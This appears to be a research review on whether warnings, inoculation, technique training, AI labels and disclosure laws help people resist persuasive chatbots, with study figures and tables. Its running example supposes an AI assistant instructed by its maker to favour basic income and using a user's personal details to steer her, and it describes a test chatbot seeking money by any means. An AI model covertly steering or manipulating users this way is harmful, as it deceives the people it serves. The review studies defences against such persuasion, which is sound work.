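McGuire cautioned against applying his results too widely. He had studied one kind of attack, an authoritative-sounding message that people were made to read, and thought it risky to assume his results would hold for attacks by friends or by an authority in the room. He also expected supportive arguments to work better on controversial subjects, where people already know that others disagree. Persuasive chatbots mostly argue about controversial subjects, in conversation. In 2016, Compton and colleagues still listed attacks in interpersonal settings among the topics inoculation researchers needed to understand better.

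### When the persuader can answer back

The writer of an inoculation message must know at least some of the arguments that people will meet. This is hard to guarantee with a chatbot, because each user may meet different arguments. Wardle, Brown and Scales (2026) point out in *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM-Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation* that each reply from the user changes the chatbot's next answer, and that researchers usually give the model only a short prompt and don't directly control how it conducts the conversation.

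Public debate about a policy draws on a limited stock of arguments, so a researcher could partly solve this problem by running a chatbot through hundreds of simulated conversations to see which ones it uses. Language models can also write the refutations. In *Towards Generalizable AI-Assisted Misinformation Inoculation* (2024), researchers gave a model an article promoting a rumour about American elections and had it write one that inoculated readers against the rumour. If Banas and Rains are right about refutational-different treatments, the refutations would not need to cover every argument.

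The chatbot's ability to reply is harder to deal with. In McGuire's and Fransen's experiments the attack was a finished essay, which could not respond to a reader's rebuttal. A chatbot can, and this seems to account for much of its persuasiveness. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) summarises earlier experiments in which chatbots weakened false beliefs by answering each user's own arguments with specific counterevidence. When researchers instructed the chatbot to persuade without counterevidence, the effect disappeared. A user who types out a prepared rebuttal shows the model which counterevidence to produce. If that rebuttal fails, she may also lose confidence in the others she prepared.

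To see where preparation would help, suppose the woman with the AI assistant now thinks a universal basic income would cost too much and discourage work. She has read a short inoculation essay that refutes two arguments for it. The first is that people kept working in trials, to which the essay responds that the trials were temporary. The second is that the payment would largely fund itself by replacing existing benefits. The essay responds that €1,000 a month for 50 million adults comes to €600 billion a year, far more than the benefits it would replace in her country.

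If the assistant brings up the trials, she can answer that people may behave differently when a payment is permanent. An essay would contain no reply to this, but the assistant can argue that people in Alaska have not stopped working, though the state has paid its residents a yearly dividend since 1982 with no planned end. Her rebuttal doesn't apply to that example. A good response is that the dividend is usually between one and two thousand dollars a year, which nobody could live on. But she has not read that response, and she would have to know the figure or stop to look it up.

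The assistant might instead argue that a basic income would reward people who look after elderly relatives unpaid. Her essay didn't mention carers, so this is the refutational-different case. Having seen two other arguments fail, she may be sceptical of this one, or may work out for herself that an allowance for carers would be cheaper. She is less prepared when the assistant brings up what she told it about her rent and says that a regular payment would let her start her course in September. An essay written for the public couldn't have anticipated an argument based on her own circumstances. The claim may also be true, which would leave no error to refute. She would need to see that a policy can help her and still be a poor use of public money.

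Now suppose she is writing a letter to her local newspaper about losing work to software. She types "What people in my position need is", and the writing tool suggests "a guaranteed income". The suggestion makes no claim about trials or costs and gives no reasons. Her prepared answers might make her pause if her view is firm and she notices that the phrase conflicts with it. Otherwise, she may accept the phrase because it finishes the sentence.

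People who resist chatbots don't always use rebuttals. Wardle and colleagues examined conversations in which a chatbot tried to talk people out of conspiracy theories they believed. Some who held out dismissed the chatbot as naive, and one told it, "You interpret everything as sunshine and rainbows." This defence takes no preparation and more facts will not easily overcome it, whatever the topic, but in those conversations it mostly protected false beliefs.

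### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to have inoculated people on a particular issue and then had them discuss it with a chatbot arguing the other side. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) notes that researchers have tested few protections of any kind against conversational AI. Its two studies, with 3,208 participants, used warnings without refutations. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, people who read the intent disclosure reported more counterarguing, although the card contained no counterarguments. So people can find some objections during a conversation once they know its purpose, but it is unclear whether ready-made ones would add much. *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (2026) proposes inoculation theory as a basis for teaching people about AI, and argues that they need to experience its failures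 as well as hear about them. The argument is conceptual, and the paper does not test it against a persuasive chatbot.

The closest experiments use AI to deliver the inoculation. Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues (2026) gave American voters AI-written refutations of election rumours, either as articles or through conversations with a chatbot. Their first wave, just before the 2024 election, had 5,432 participants. The experiment did not include a second AI that tried to persuade participants.

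In *Conversational Inoculation to Enhance Resistance to Misinformation*, Szabó, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested training closer to the skill the woman would need. Their 65 participants prepared to defend true statements about health by reading about the subject, by researching and writing refutations, or by debating it with a chatbot that made them practise their answers. They then read a persuasive five-paragraph article that argued against the statement and misused citations. After adjusting for participants' initial susceptibility, the researchers found that practice with the chatbot produced more resistance than reading or writing. Rehearsing answers against an opponent who responds may prepare people for a conversation better than reading an essay does. However, the sample was small, participants read the article immediately after preparing, and the article could not respond to the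 answers they had practised.

A direct test would need at least three groups talking to the same persuasive chatbot: one given no warning, one given a warning, and one given a warning and refutations. The groups would also have to be large. In the earlier numerical example, warned users still moved 6 points. If refutations reduced that to 3, their effect size would be only 0.125, and detecting it with the conventional 80 per cent probability would take about 1,000 people per group, or fewer if the researchers adjusted for starting attitudes. The researchers could also instruct half the chatbots to move on to a new argument whenever a user objected, to measure how much of the protection is lost when a chatbot can answer objections.

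## Can people be trained to recognise an AI's persuasive techniques?

Nobody can predict every argument that people will meet, so psychologists have also tried teaching them about persuasive methods instead of specific claims. Many false claims rely on the same few tricks, such as blaming a scapegoat or pretending that there are only two options. Someone who has learned a trick might recognise it in a claim they have never seen refuted.

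Technique training teaches people to recognise persuasive methods. It works like inoculation, except that the refutation explains what is wrong with a method. Researchers disagree about whether the training makes people better at telling true from false, and the few trials of training about AI have had conflicting results.

### Games and videos

The best-known example is Bad News, a free browser game that more than a million people have played. Players act as a fake news producer and have to master six techniques, including stirring up emotions, impersonating other people and spreading conspiracy theories. In *Fake news game confers psychological resistance against online misinformation*, Roozenbeek and van der Linden (2019) found that players rated misleading headlines as less reliable after the game than before it.

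Videos take less time. Roozenbeek, van der Linden and colleagues (2022) made five for *Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media*, each about a minute and a half long. Each video warns viewers that they may meet misleading content, explains why one technique misleads, and gives a harmless, funny example. In six experiments, 6,464 participants watched one of these videos or a neutral one and then rated ten made-up social media posts. They saw a randomly chosen version of each post, either one that used the technique or a similar one that didn't.

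The table shows how much each video widened the difference between people's ratings of the two versions, as an effect size (*d*).

| Technique in the video | Recognising the technique | Judging trustworthiness | Willingness to share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional language | 0.49 | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| Incoherent arguments | 0.62 | 0.19 | 0.10 |
| False choice between two options | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.22 |
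| Scapegoating | 0.28 | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| Attacking the person | 0.45 | 0.19 | 0.19 |

The three smallest figures are not statistically significant. The improvement in spotting tricks (first column) is large for 90 seconds of teaching, but the effects on trust and sharing are much smaller.

Roozenbeek and colleagues also ran two of the videos as advertisements on YouTube, where about 967,000 people watched them. Within a day, some viewers saw a headline and had to identify the technique it used. They did better than similar users who had not seen the advertisement, by at most 4.5 percentage points. The effect size for proportions was *h* = 0.09, just below the 0.10 that the researchers had set in advance as the smallest effect that mattered.

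### Discernment or suspicion?

People who reject more false posts after training may have become better at telling false posts from true ones, or only more suspicious of all posts. Signal detection theory, which grew out of work with radar operators in the Second World War, separates the two. Operators who report every blip instead of waiting until they are certain catch more aircraft but also raise more false alarms. They can make this change without getting any better at telling an aircraft from static.

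Applied to news, the theory assumes that each post gives the reader an impression of how true it is. True posts seem truer on average than false ones, but the impressions overlap. The reader believes every post that seems true enough to pass some threshold. Discrimination, written *d′*, is the distance between the average impressions from true and false posts, measured in standard deviations. Response bias depends on where the reader sets the threshold.

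The figures below describe an invented reader who sees 100 true posts and 100 false ones.

| | True posts believed | False posts believed | Gap | *d′* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 80 | 40 | 40 | 1.1 |
| After: somewhat more suspicious | 63 | 23 | 40 | 1.1 |
| After: much more suspicious | 26 | 4 | 22 | 1.1 |
| After: more discerning | 80 | 23 | 57 | 1.6 |

*d′* is the difference between the two shares after each is converted into a position on the standard bell curve. Before training, 80 per cent converts to 0.84 and 40 per cent to −0.25, so *d′* is 1.09.

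A study that measured only belief in false posts would not distinguish the somewhat suspicious reader from the discerning one, because both now believe 23 false posts. But the suspicious reader has also stopped believing 17 true posts. A better measure is the gap between the number of true posts and the number of false posts a reader believes, though it can still mislead. The gap shrinks to 22 for the much more suspicious reader, even though she can tell true from false as well as before.

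When most of what people read is true, extra suspicion makes them reject many more true posts than false ones. If 95 of every 100 posts were true, the somewhat suspicious reader would reject 16 more true posts than before and just under one more false post.

In *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News*, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023) applied this reasoning to five earlier studies of Bad News and Go Viral!, a similar game. Participants had rated headlines on a scale, so the researchers could treat every point on it as a possible cutoff between true and false, and measure how well people told the two apart across all the cutoffs. Where the true and false headlines were comparable, the games made players more likely to call any headline false but no better at telling true from false.

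*Mixed News about the Bad News Game* (Graham, Skov and colleagues, 2023) found the same pattern in new data. Four student teams ran the experiment separately, and a total of 353 participants rated tweets before and after playing either Bad News or Tetris. Among the Bad News players, belief in false tweets fell by 0.58 standard deviations and belief in true tweets fell by 0.51, and the players did not get better at telling the two apart.

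One large Indian study found a clear improvement (*d* = 0.45), but all 1,002 participants rated one set of headlines before the game and another afterwards, and the second set may have been easier. Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2025), in *Re-examining the bad news game*, gave about half of their 150 Indian participants the sets in reverse order. Participants' ability to tell true headlines from false ones barely changed (0.04), and this time suspicion didn't rise significantly either. But each set contained only two true headlines, which provides very little evidence of how people judge true news.

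### Pooled results that disagree

The inoculation researchers replied with much more data. In *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation*, Simchon, Zipori and colleagues (2025) reanalysed 33 experiments with 37,025 participants and found that both games and videos made people better at telling misinformation from reliable information without making them more suspicious.

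*The Impact of Prebunking Interventions Against Misinformation on Discrimination Ability and Criterion*, which pools individual answers from 30 experiments with 30,530 participants, instead reports that inoculation and media literacy training made people stricter but no better at discriminating. Financial incentives improved discrimination without making people stricter, so some of the problem may be that people don't usually try very hard. Another synthesis, *Effects of Prebunking Interventions on Misinformation*, covers 85,373 participants but can't resolve the disagreement, because it assesses only how people respond to misleading content.

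In *Helping people spot misinformation*, Stafford finds the reply by Simchon and colleagues fairly persuasive but points out that all 33 experiments came from the same extended research group. If the experiments share a flaw, such as false items that are unrealistically easy to spot, adding more of them doesn't remove it.

The choice of test items probably explains part of the disagreement. In the video experiments, Roozenbeek and colleagues wrote manipulative posts that displayed a technique clearly but weren't necessarily false. Someone who has just learned the technique should be able to tell them from the neutral versions. Real headlines are harder to judge because true ones can have the same features. Bad News teaches players to treat polarisation as a warning sign, but Seabrooke and colleagues cite research showing that reputable newspapers covered Covid-19 in a highly polarised way.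 Recognising techniques helps people judge truth only to the extent that false content uses them more than true content does. The choice of test items can't be the whole explanation, though, because Simchon and colleagues found an improvement for games as well.

Practice with feedback might help. In *Feedback Exercises Boost Discernment of Misinformation for Gamified Inoculation Interventions*, Leder, Schellinger and colleagues report that adding feedback exercises to inoculation games made the games better at improving people's discernment of misinformation. According to Seabrooke and colleagues, the gain was real but tiny, at 0.06 standard deviations in one of the experiments.

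### How fast the benefit fades

Most experiments test people within minutes of the training, including 35 of the 42 studies pooled in *Psychological Inoculation for Credibility Assessment, Sharing Intention, and Discernment of Misinformation* (Lu, Hu and colleagues, 2023). *Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation* (Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues, 2025) reports five experiments with 11,759 participants that tested people up to a month after training. The experiments compared two kinds of technique training with a text that refuted one false claim, that scientists disagree about whether humans cause global warming. The table gives effect sizes in favour of the trained group.

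| Treatment | Straight away | After 8 or 9 days | After 29 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text refuting the climate claim | 0.74 | 0.38 | 0.28 |
| Bad News game | 0.78 | 0.24 (not significant) | not significant |
| Video on emotional language | 0.30 | not measured | 0.23 |

The figures for the game cover only ratings of misleading posts, so people may simply have become less suspicious over time. The video's effect seems to hold up best, but everyone in that experiment took a test straight after watching, and Maertens and colleagues think that such a test can itself refresh people's memory. Overall, they conclude that without a booster the effects of games and videos were no longer statistically significant within two weeks, while the effect of the text could last about a month.

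The researchers also tested different boosters nine days after the video. A second video that went over the technique again raised the effect at 29 days to 0.44. One that only reminded people of the threat from misinformation left it at 0.26, hardly more than with no booster. Memory of the training predicted people's resistance better than how motivated they felt to defend themselves, which adds to doubts about whether threat contributes much to the effect of inoculation.

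Technique training therefore applies more broadly than refuting a specific claim, but its effects fade somewhat sooner. Maertens and colleagues suggest that people remember a specific refutation more easily and more readily notice when they need it. PsyPost's *Data from 28000 people reveals which conspiracy debunking strategies tend to work* similarly reports that checking specific claims worked better against conspiracy theories than general appeals to be sceptical.

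### Playing the part of a language model

Games like Bad News teach people to examine content. Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Train Yourself as an LLM*, tried teaching them about the machine that produces it. Their 15-minute tutorial, LLMimic, has the user play a language model through three stages of its training:

- In pretraining, she predicts the next word of a text from a list of probabilities, and meets examples of stereotypes and manipulation.
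- In supervised fine-tuning, she learns to answer questions by imitating sample answers, and produces messages that persuade someone to lose weight.
- In reinforcement learning from human feedback, she picks which of two acceptable answers would earn the higher reward, and sees how models use emotional appeals and personal details.

In a 2 by 3 experiment, the researchers randomly assigned 274 American adults to LLMimic or to an 11-minute video on the history of AI, and then to one of three encounters with a chatbot that adapted its messages to their age, gender and similar details. In the first, the chatbot asked for a donation to Save the Children. In the second, which OpenAI devised as a test of manipulation, it tried to get money by any means and for no particular cause. In the third, a hotel booking, the system marked certain hotels as "Featured" and the researchers recorded whether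 people chose the one it was promoting.

| Encounter | Persuaded after the history video | Persuaded after LLMimic |
|---|---|---|
| Charity donation | 41 of 54 (75.9%) | 36 of 52 (69.2%) |
| Request for money without a cause | 11 of 34 (32.4%) | 11 of 42 (26.2%) |
| Hotel booking | 27 of 45 (60.0%) | 21 of 47 (44.7%) |
| All three | 79 of 133 (59.4%) | 68 of 141 (48.2%) |

Overall, LLMimic cut the odds of being persuaded by 42 per cent, which corresponds to a fall of 11 percentage points in the share of people persuaded. Part of that fall arose because more of the LLMimic group happened to face the request for money, which persuaded few people in either group. Weighting the three encounters equally reduces the difference to about 9 points. The overall result is only just significant, with an odds ratio of 0.58 and a 95 per cent interval from 0.34 to 0.99, where 1 would mean no effect. No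 single encounter showed a significant effect by itself.

The money was also imaginary, as participants could spend up to $100 but knew that nobody would charge them. Other training in recognising persuasive techniques tends to fade within two weeks, and the experiment can't show whether this protection would last longer because Fan and colleagues did not test people again later.

The LLMimic study reports signs of discernment, but the evidence is thin. The training lowered donations to a real charity and payments to the manipulative chatbot by about the same number of points. Among people who paid anything, those trained with LLMimic gave more to the charity and less to the manipulative chatbot, but only 11 people in each group paid the chatbot. Trained participants also rated the hotel chatbot as more truthful, but that score came from a question about whether they had enough information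 to make an informed decision, which people can have without having been told the truth.

It is also unclear why the tutorial worked. It raised people's scores on a questionnaire about AI literacy, but those scores did not predict who resisted. The groups did not differ significantly on the two questions closest to the training's purpose, which covered whether people notice AI influencing their everyday decisions and whether they can prevent it. Playing a game may simply have left people more alert than watching a lecture did.

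### Lessons about wrong answers

Puppart and Aru (2025) tested a shorter lesson and got a worse result in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*. They gave some high-school students a text explaining how ChatGPT works, where it fails and how to use it properly. All the students then solved maths puzzles with ChatGPT's suggestions, half of which were wrong. Students followed about half of the wrong suggestions, and the lesson did not significantly reduce this, but it led them to ignore more of the correct suggestions.

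These students became more suspicious without gaining the usual benefit. A wrong answer to a maths puzzle looks much like a right one, so someone who knows that ChatGPT makes mistakes still has to work through the puzzle to tell whether its answer is wrong.

Other lessons have had better results. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) reports that an AI literacy intervention improved how students regulated their use of a language model in a science task. A brief literacy warning also gave some protection against a politically persuasive chatbot. These studies measured different skills, since managing one's use of a helpful tool differs from resisting one set up to persuade.

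### When there is no technique to see

Technique training depends on misleading content looking different from honest content. The woman's assistant tells her, truthfully, that people in basic income trials kept working. This remark uses none of the techniques taught in the game and the videos, so checking for them would give her no clue that it could be misleading.

Accurate facts may be a large part of what makes chatbots persuasive. In the experiments on false beliefs described earlier, a chatbot that had to argue without counterevidence had no effect. When the facts are accurate, the technique left to recognise is selection, as when the assistant mentions the trials but leaves out the cost. Someone who doesn't know the rest of the evidence may not be able to tell a one-sided set of facts from a fair one.

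The slanted remark and an honest one make nearly the same impression on her, so in signal detection terms her *d′* is close to zero. Training that gives her no new way to tell them apart can only move her threshold, and she would then reject honest advice about as often as slanted advice. To raise *d′* she needs more information, which she could get by asking the assistant for the case against basic income or by looking the policy up elsewhere. A lesson could teach her to do this habitually, but it would take effort every time and she would usually find nothing wrong.

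Training could also make people overconfident. Four of the five videos made viewers more confident that they could spot the technique, by up to half a standard deviation. A confident viewer who finds no scapegoating or outrage in a remark might take that as a sign of good faith, though the experiments did not test this.

Of the three encounters in Fan and colleagues' experiment, the hotel booking comes closest to quiet steering. It showed the largest difference, 15 points, and people who had used LLMimic also spent longer with the chatbot before choosing. Knowledge about the AI itself might carry over to cases like this better than a list of tricks, because it gives people a reason to look further even when nothing seems wrong. But with 92 participants, the data are also consistent with no effect, and the "Featured" label was plainly visible.

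A writing tool's suggestions, such as "a guaranteed income" in the woman's letter, give people even less to recognise. Any slant would show only if many suggestions leaned the same way. Seabrooke and colleagues think people judge news largely by intuition, which practice on many examples with feedback may train better than explicit rules do. A trainer could apply this to writing tools by having people use a series of them, some neutral and some instructed to favour one side, asking them to guess which were biased, and telling them after each guess whether they were right. The series would need to include plenty of neutral tools, or people could score well by calling every tool biased.

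## Does it help to know who or what is speaking?

People can judge a remark by who is making it, even when its wording shows no slant. Carl Hovland's group at Yale, which did much of the early research on persuasion, split a speaker's credibility into expertise, or how likely she is to know the truth, and trustworthiness, or how likely she is to tell it. Speakers seem less trustworthy when they appear to have a stake in the outcome. A doctor who takes money from a drug's manufacturer may know as much about the drug as any other doctor, but has a reason to emphasize its benefits and leave out its side effects.

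A label that only identifies the speaker as an AI has had small and inconsistent effects on persuasion. Warning people that an AI leaned against their political side reduced persuasion by about a quarter, but the AI in that experiment was correcting their mistakes.

Facts about a speaker can affect a person's judgement only if they come to mind while the person is making it, a condition called source salience. Suppose the company behind the woman's assistant earns most of its money from firms that replace office staff with its software. It would face less public anger if the state supported the people who lost their jobs, so it has an interest in basic income. She may have read all this in a newspaper. But she is comparing courses when the assistant mentions her rent. If the company's interest doesn't occur to her then, or later when she makes up her mind about the policy, she will give the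 remark its full weight despite knowing about that interest.

### How a message can outlast its source

During the Second World War, Hovland and his colleagues showed American soldiers an army propaganda film and compared their opinions with those of soldiers who had not seen it. The gap was wider nine weeks after the film than five days after. The researchers called this delayed gain the sleeper effect, and suspected that the soldiers had forgotten the source of the arguments sooner than the arguments themselves.

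In 1951 Hovland and Weiss found that most people could still name an untrustworthy source after a delay, which made forgetting the source a poor explanation. Instead, the link between source and message seemed to weaken, so that people could "remember what was said without thinking about who said it".

A 1953 test fits this account. Kelman and Hovland discredited a speaker and measured opinions after the message and again later. Just before the second measurement, they reminded some people who the speaker had been. Kumkale and Albarracín (2004), in *The Sleeper Effect in Persuasion*, calculate that the reminded people moved 0.21 standard deviations away from the speaker's position between the two measurements, while the others moved 0.11 towards it. Neither change is clearly different from zero, so this evidence is suggestive at best.

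Later researchers often failed to find the sleeper effect, and they used the name for two different patterns. In a relative sleeper effect, a trusted speaker's advantage over a distrusted one shrinks, which can happen simply because the trusted speaker's influence fades. In an absolute sleeper effect, people who heard the distrusted speaker become more persuaded over time, which is the worrying pattern for anyone who relies on warnings about sources.

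Kumkale and Albarracín pooled 72 sets of results, in which the group that received a discredited message typically had only 27 people. That group's agreement rose by 0.08 standard deviations between the first measurement and the later one. Agreement rose by the same amount among people who had received no message, so on average there was no absolute sleeper effect. The effect did appear, with a rise of 0.25 standard deviations, when people had the ability and motivation to think about the message and learned only afterwards that its source was unreliable. Agreement also rose more when the discrediting information had at first cancelled nearly all of the message's effect, because this left more room for a later increase.

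The importance of when people learn about the source had emerged from many failed attempts to produce a sleeper effect. Pratkanis, Leippe and colleagues (1988), in *In Search of Reliable Persuasion Effects*, ran 16 experiments in which a computer showed people short messages about products or policies and asked for their opinions after varying delays. Only five of the 26 tests produced a significant sleeper effect, and in four of those five, people had learned about the source after reading the message.

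In their seventeenth experiment, Pratkanis and colleagues repeated an earlier successful study. People read an article against the four-day working week, underlined its main arguments, read a note saying the article was false, and rated how trustworthy its source was. Their agreement with the article rose over the next six weeks (effect size 0.30). When people read the note before the article, the effect size was −0.08.

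Pratkanis and colleagues concluded that the article and the note act like two opposing messages, and that the note's influence fades faster. A reader who sees the note after the article has already formed an opinion of the arguments. Knowing from the start that the source is unreliable would presumably let her discount each argument as she read it, so the article would have less influence to regain later.

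The sleeper effect is a reason to tell people about a source before they meet its message. If the woman learns a week after her conversation that the company had instructed the assistant to praise basic income, she may dismiss the remark about rent at first but find it convincing two months later. *Nevertheless, partisanship persisted* applies the same reasoning to "disputed" labels on fake news, which helped only briefly. But the sleeper effect depends on people thinking carefully about the message, and they may give a passing remark very little thought.

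Albarracin, Kumkale and Vento (2017), in *How People Can Become Persuaded by Weak Messages Presented by Credible Communicators*, report that weak messages from credible sources can also become more persuasive over time.

### Labels that say "AI"

A label that identifies a speaker as an AI doesn't describe the speaker's expertise, honesty or interests. The label's effect therefore depends on what people already believe about AIs.

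In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) gave 1,601 Americans a message of about 100 words on one of four policy questions, such as whether colleges should pay their athletes salaries. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote all the messages. The researchers told one group that their message came from "an expert AI model", told another that it came from a human policy expert, and told a third nothing about the author.

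On average, people moved 9.74 points towards the message on a scale from 0 to 100. The shift was 9.44 points with the AI label, 10.73 with the human label and 9.35 with no label, and none of the differences was significant. The labels also didn't significantly change how accurate people thought the message was or how willing they were to share it. Disbelief in the labels can't explain these results, because 94.6 per cent of the people who saw the AI label and 89.3 per cent of those who saw the human label believed it.

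The difference between the AI label and no label was 0.11 points, with an interval from −1.73 to 1.96. An AI label might therefore remove up to about a fifth of a message's effect, but the data rule out anything close to half. Calling the model an expert may have offset some of the distrust that a plainer label would cause. Older readers were an exception, since messages with the AI label persuaded them about 3 points less than messages with the human label.

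One experiment found a similar result in conversations. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, had 955 people discuss a conspiracy theory or another unsupported belief they held with GPT-4o, which argued against it. Some expected an AI and others an "expert". Confidence in the belief fell by about 10 points for conspiracy theories and 5 points for the other beliefs, with no significant difference between the labels. In comments afterwards, 45 per cent of the "expert" group clearly took the expert for a human, while 21 per cent suspected an AI. Excluding those who suspected an AI did not change the result.

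Two other experiments found that people were persuaded more when they believed they were talking to a human. *Can ChatGPT Change Your Mind?* (Goel, 2025) describes one in which ChatGPT disputed people's false political beliefs while presented as ChatGPT, a human expert or a layperson. People changed their minds more when they believed they were talking to a human expert, but not when they believed they were talking to ChatGPT.

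In *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026) used the same kind of conversation on conspiracy theories about COVID-19. Confidence in the theory fell by 7 points when people knew they were talking to an AI, and by about 13 when they thought their partner was a communication student, a journalist or a trainee social worker. The researchers had expected the reverse, because they thought people would see an AI as neutral. Instead, people rated the AI as less neutral than the supposed human and as a greater threat to their freedom to decide. Part of the gap may come from the exclusion of 87 people who doubted that their partner was human, since people who see through a deception may also be harder to persuade.

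Tomaino (2026), in *From People to Prompts*, reports the opposite pattern. Participants discussed a matter of opinion, such as whether morning or evening exercise is better, with a partner they believed was either an AI or another participant. An AI wrote all the replies and argued against each person's view. People who thought they were talking to an AI argued less and changed their minds more. In pilot studies, people had described AI as hard to persuade, often because they thought it had no real opinions or a hard-coded position, so they saw little point in arguing. If this holds more widely, labeling a speaker as an AI could weaken the counterarguing that other warnings try to encourage.

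| Study | Subject | Alternative to the AI label | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallegos and colleagues | Little-discussed policies | Policy expert, or no label | No significant difference |
| Boissin and colleagues | Conspiracy theories and other unsupported beliefs | "Expert" | No significant difference |
| Goel | False political beliefs | Human expert, or layperson | Human expert persuaded more |
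| Ballot and colleagues | COVID-19 conspiracy theories | Student, journalist or trainee social worker | Human persuaded more |
| Tomaino | Matters of opinion, such as when to exercise | Another participant | AI persuaded more |

The studies may disagree partly because they used different topics. Few people suspect an AI of having an agenda about morning exercise, so its perceived stubbornness may be what matters. People have more reason to question whether a speaker is neutral about a pandemic. Ballot and colleagues suggest that people are warier of AI on health topics, and that attitudes to chatbots had worsened by the time they ran their study. No study has directly tested either explanation.

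Most of these experiments compare an AI with a supposed human, so they show how much persuasiveness a bot could gain or lose by posing as a person. That matters on social media, where readers may not know who wrote a post. But people who open an AI assistant already know they are talking to an AI, so the relevant comparison for them is between a label and no label. Gallegos and colleagues came closer to this situation by including unlabelled messages. So did Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, who found that an identity label made almost no difference to a chatbot's persuasiveness.

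### What the law requires chatbots to disclose

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required chatbot providers to tell users clearly, by their first interaction at the latest, that they are dealing with an AI. Providers can omit the notice where this would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect person, and some systems used to detect and investigate crime are exempt.

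The article also requires organisations to disclose when they use AI to generate published text that informs the public on matters of public interest, unless a human has reviewed the text and someone holds editorial responsibility for it. A campaign could therefore publish AI-written arguments much like those in Gallegos and colleagues' experiment without a label if an editor had checked them and taken responsibility.

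California's companion chatbot law, SB 243, took effect in January 2026. It applies to chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations, and exempts bots used only for purposes such as customer service. If a reasonable person could mistake the chatbot for a human, its operator must state clearly and conspicuously that it is artificial. When operators know that a user is a minor, they must disclose that the chatbot is an AI and, by default, remind the user at least every three hours of a continuing conversation that it is not human and that they should take a break.

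The legally required three-hour reminder is meant to keep the source salient, on the assumption that users can know they are talking to an AI and still lose sight of it. A permanent banner such as "This chatbot is AI", which Ibrahim and colleagues included among their warnings, reminds users continuously. But these notices only remind users what kind of thing is speaking. The woman's assistant could satisfy the disclosure rules in both laws and still praise basic income on its maker's instructions.

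### An AI on the other side

A notice about an AI's political leaning gives people a reason to distrust what it says about politics. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) tested such notices in the experiment on economic misconceptions mentioned earlier. The 2,144 American participants each held at least one of six misconceptions, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves or that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing. ChatGPT argued for the economists' view over three rounds of conversation and was told not to invent evidence or deceive.

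Before the conversation, one group read nothing and another read a general notice that AI systems may be biased. In a third group, Republicans read that the AI's training data leaned left, and Democrats read that it leaned right. The fourth group read a stronger version of this message, with a photograph and facts about Sam Altman, a co-founder of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. Republicans read that Altman had once compared Donald Trump to Hitler, and Democrats read that he had given $1 million to Trump's inaugural fund.

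| Notice | Fall in agreement with the misconception (scale of 0 to 4) | Persuasion removed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.20 | |
| AI systems may be biased | about 1.17 | 2% (not significant) |
| This AI leans against your side | 0.93 | 23% (interval 9 to 35) |
| The same, with facts about Altman | 0.86 | 28% (interval 16 to 40) |

Among people who had held their misconception strongly, 34.4 per cent of those who saw no notice gave it up completely, compared with 22.1 per cent of those who read the strongest notice. The percentages in the table may understate the protection, because the researchers selected people who had endorsed a misconception, and some of them would probably have given a milder answer the second time even without a conversation. If that accounted for 0.20 of the fall in every group, the strongest notice would have removed 34 per cent of the persuasion.

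The general notice had almost no effect, perhaps because readers couldn't tell from it which statements to doubt. The strongest notice made people write more and argue more with the chatbot, whereas Tomaino's participants had seen little point in arguing with an AI. Apparently people will argue with a machine if they think it represents their opponents. DiGiuseppe and Robison interpret this as motivated reasoning, in which people look for reasons to keep a view that suits their political side.

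The notice made people harder to persuade, but here that mainly helped them keep their mistaken beliefs. The experiment had no group in which ChatGPT argued for a misconception, so we don't know whether the notice would have reduced persuasion towards false beliefs by more than 28 per cent. If it would have reduced persuasion towards true and false beliefs equally, it made people more suspicious but no better at telling true claims from false ones.

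The design gives some reason to expect that outcome. Republicans and Democrats read opposite accounts of the same chatbot, each using true facts about Altman chosen to put that group off, and both groups resisted the chatbot more. The notice is therefore unlikely to have worked by alerting both groups to a real slant in the chatbot's arguments. A politician could use the same method to discredit any AI whose corrections were inconvenient, and Trump has already called AI "woke".

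However, even the strongest notice left nearly three quarters of the correction intact, and people who argue give the chatbot a chance to answer. The notice did not make people more likely to dismiss the chatbot's evidence without considering it, although dismissiveness was harder to measure than arguing.

A warning about partisan bias might also fail to help the woman. The published version of the study, *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, suggests that claims of bias may matter less on non-political subjects, such as career advice. She might reasonably decide that political bias doesn't matter when choosing a course, and no longer be thinking about it when the conversation turns to basic income.

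Information about a speaker's interest is most useful when it concerns the claim at hand. A user who is told "The company has instructed this assistant to favour basic income" has a reason to ask for the case against the policy, but no particular reason to distrust the assistant's advice about courses. A broader warning, such as "This assistant leans left", casts doubt on hundreds of statements, many of them accurate.

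## Does it help to be told that a chatbot is trying to persuade?

Warnings reduce how much chatbots change people's political attitudes. In three experiments from 2026, people who read that a chatbot might be trying to persuade them, or definitely was, changed their views less than people who had the same kind of conversation without a warning. The warnings reduced the change by between a quarter and a half. Similar notices had smaller and statistically uncertain effects on belief in conspiracy theories and on which books people chose with the help of a shopping chatbot.

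### One chatbot, three notices

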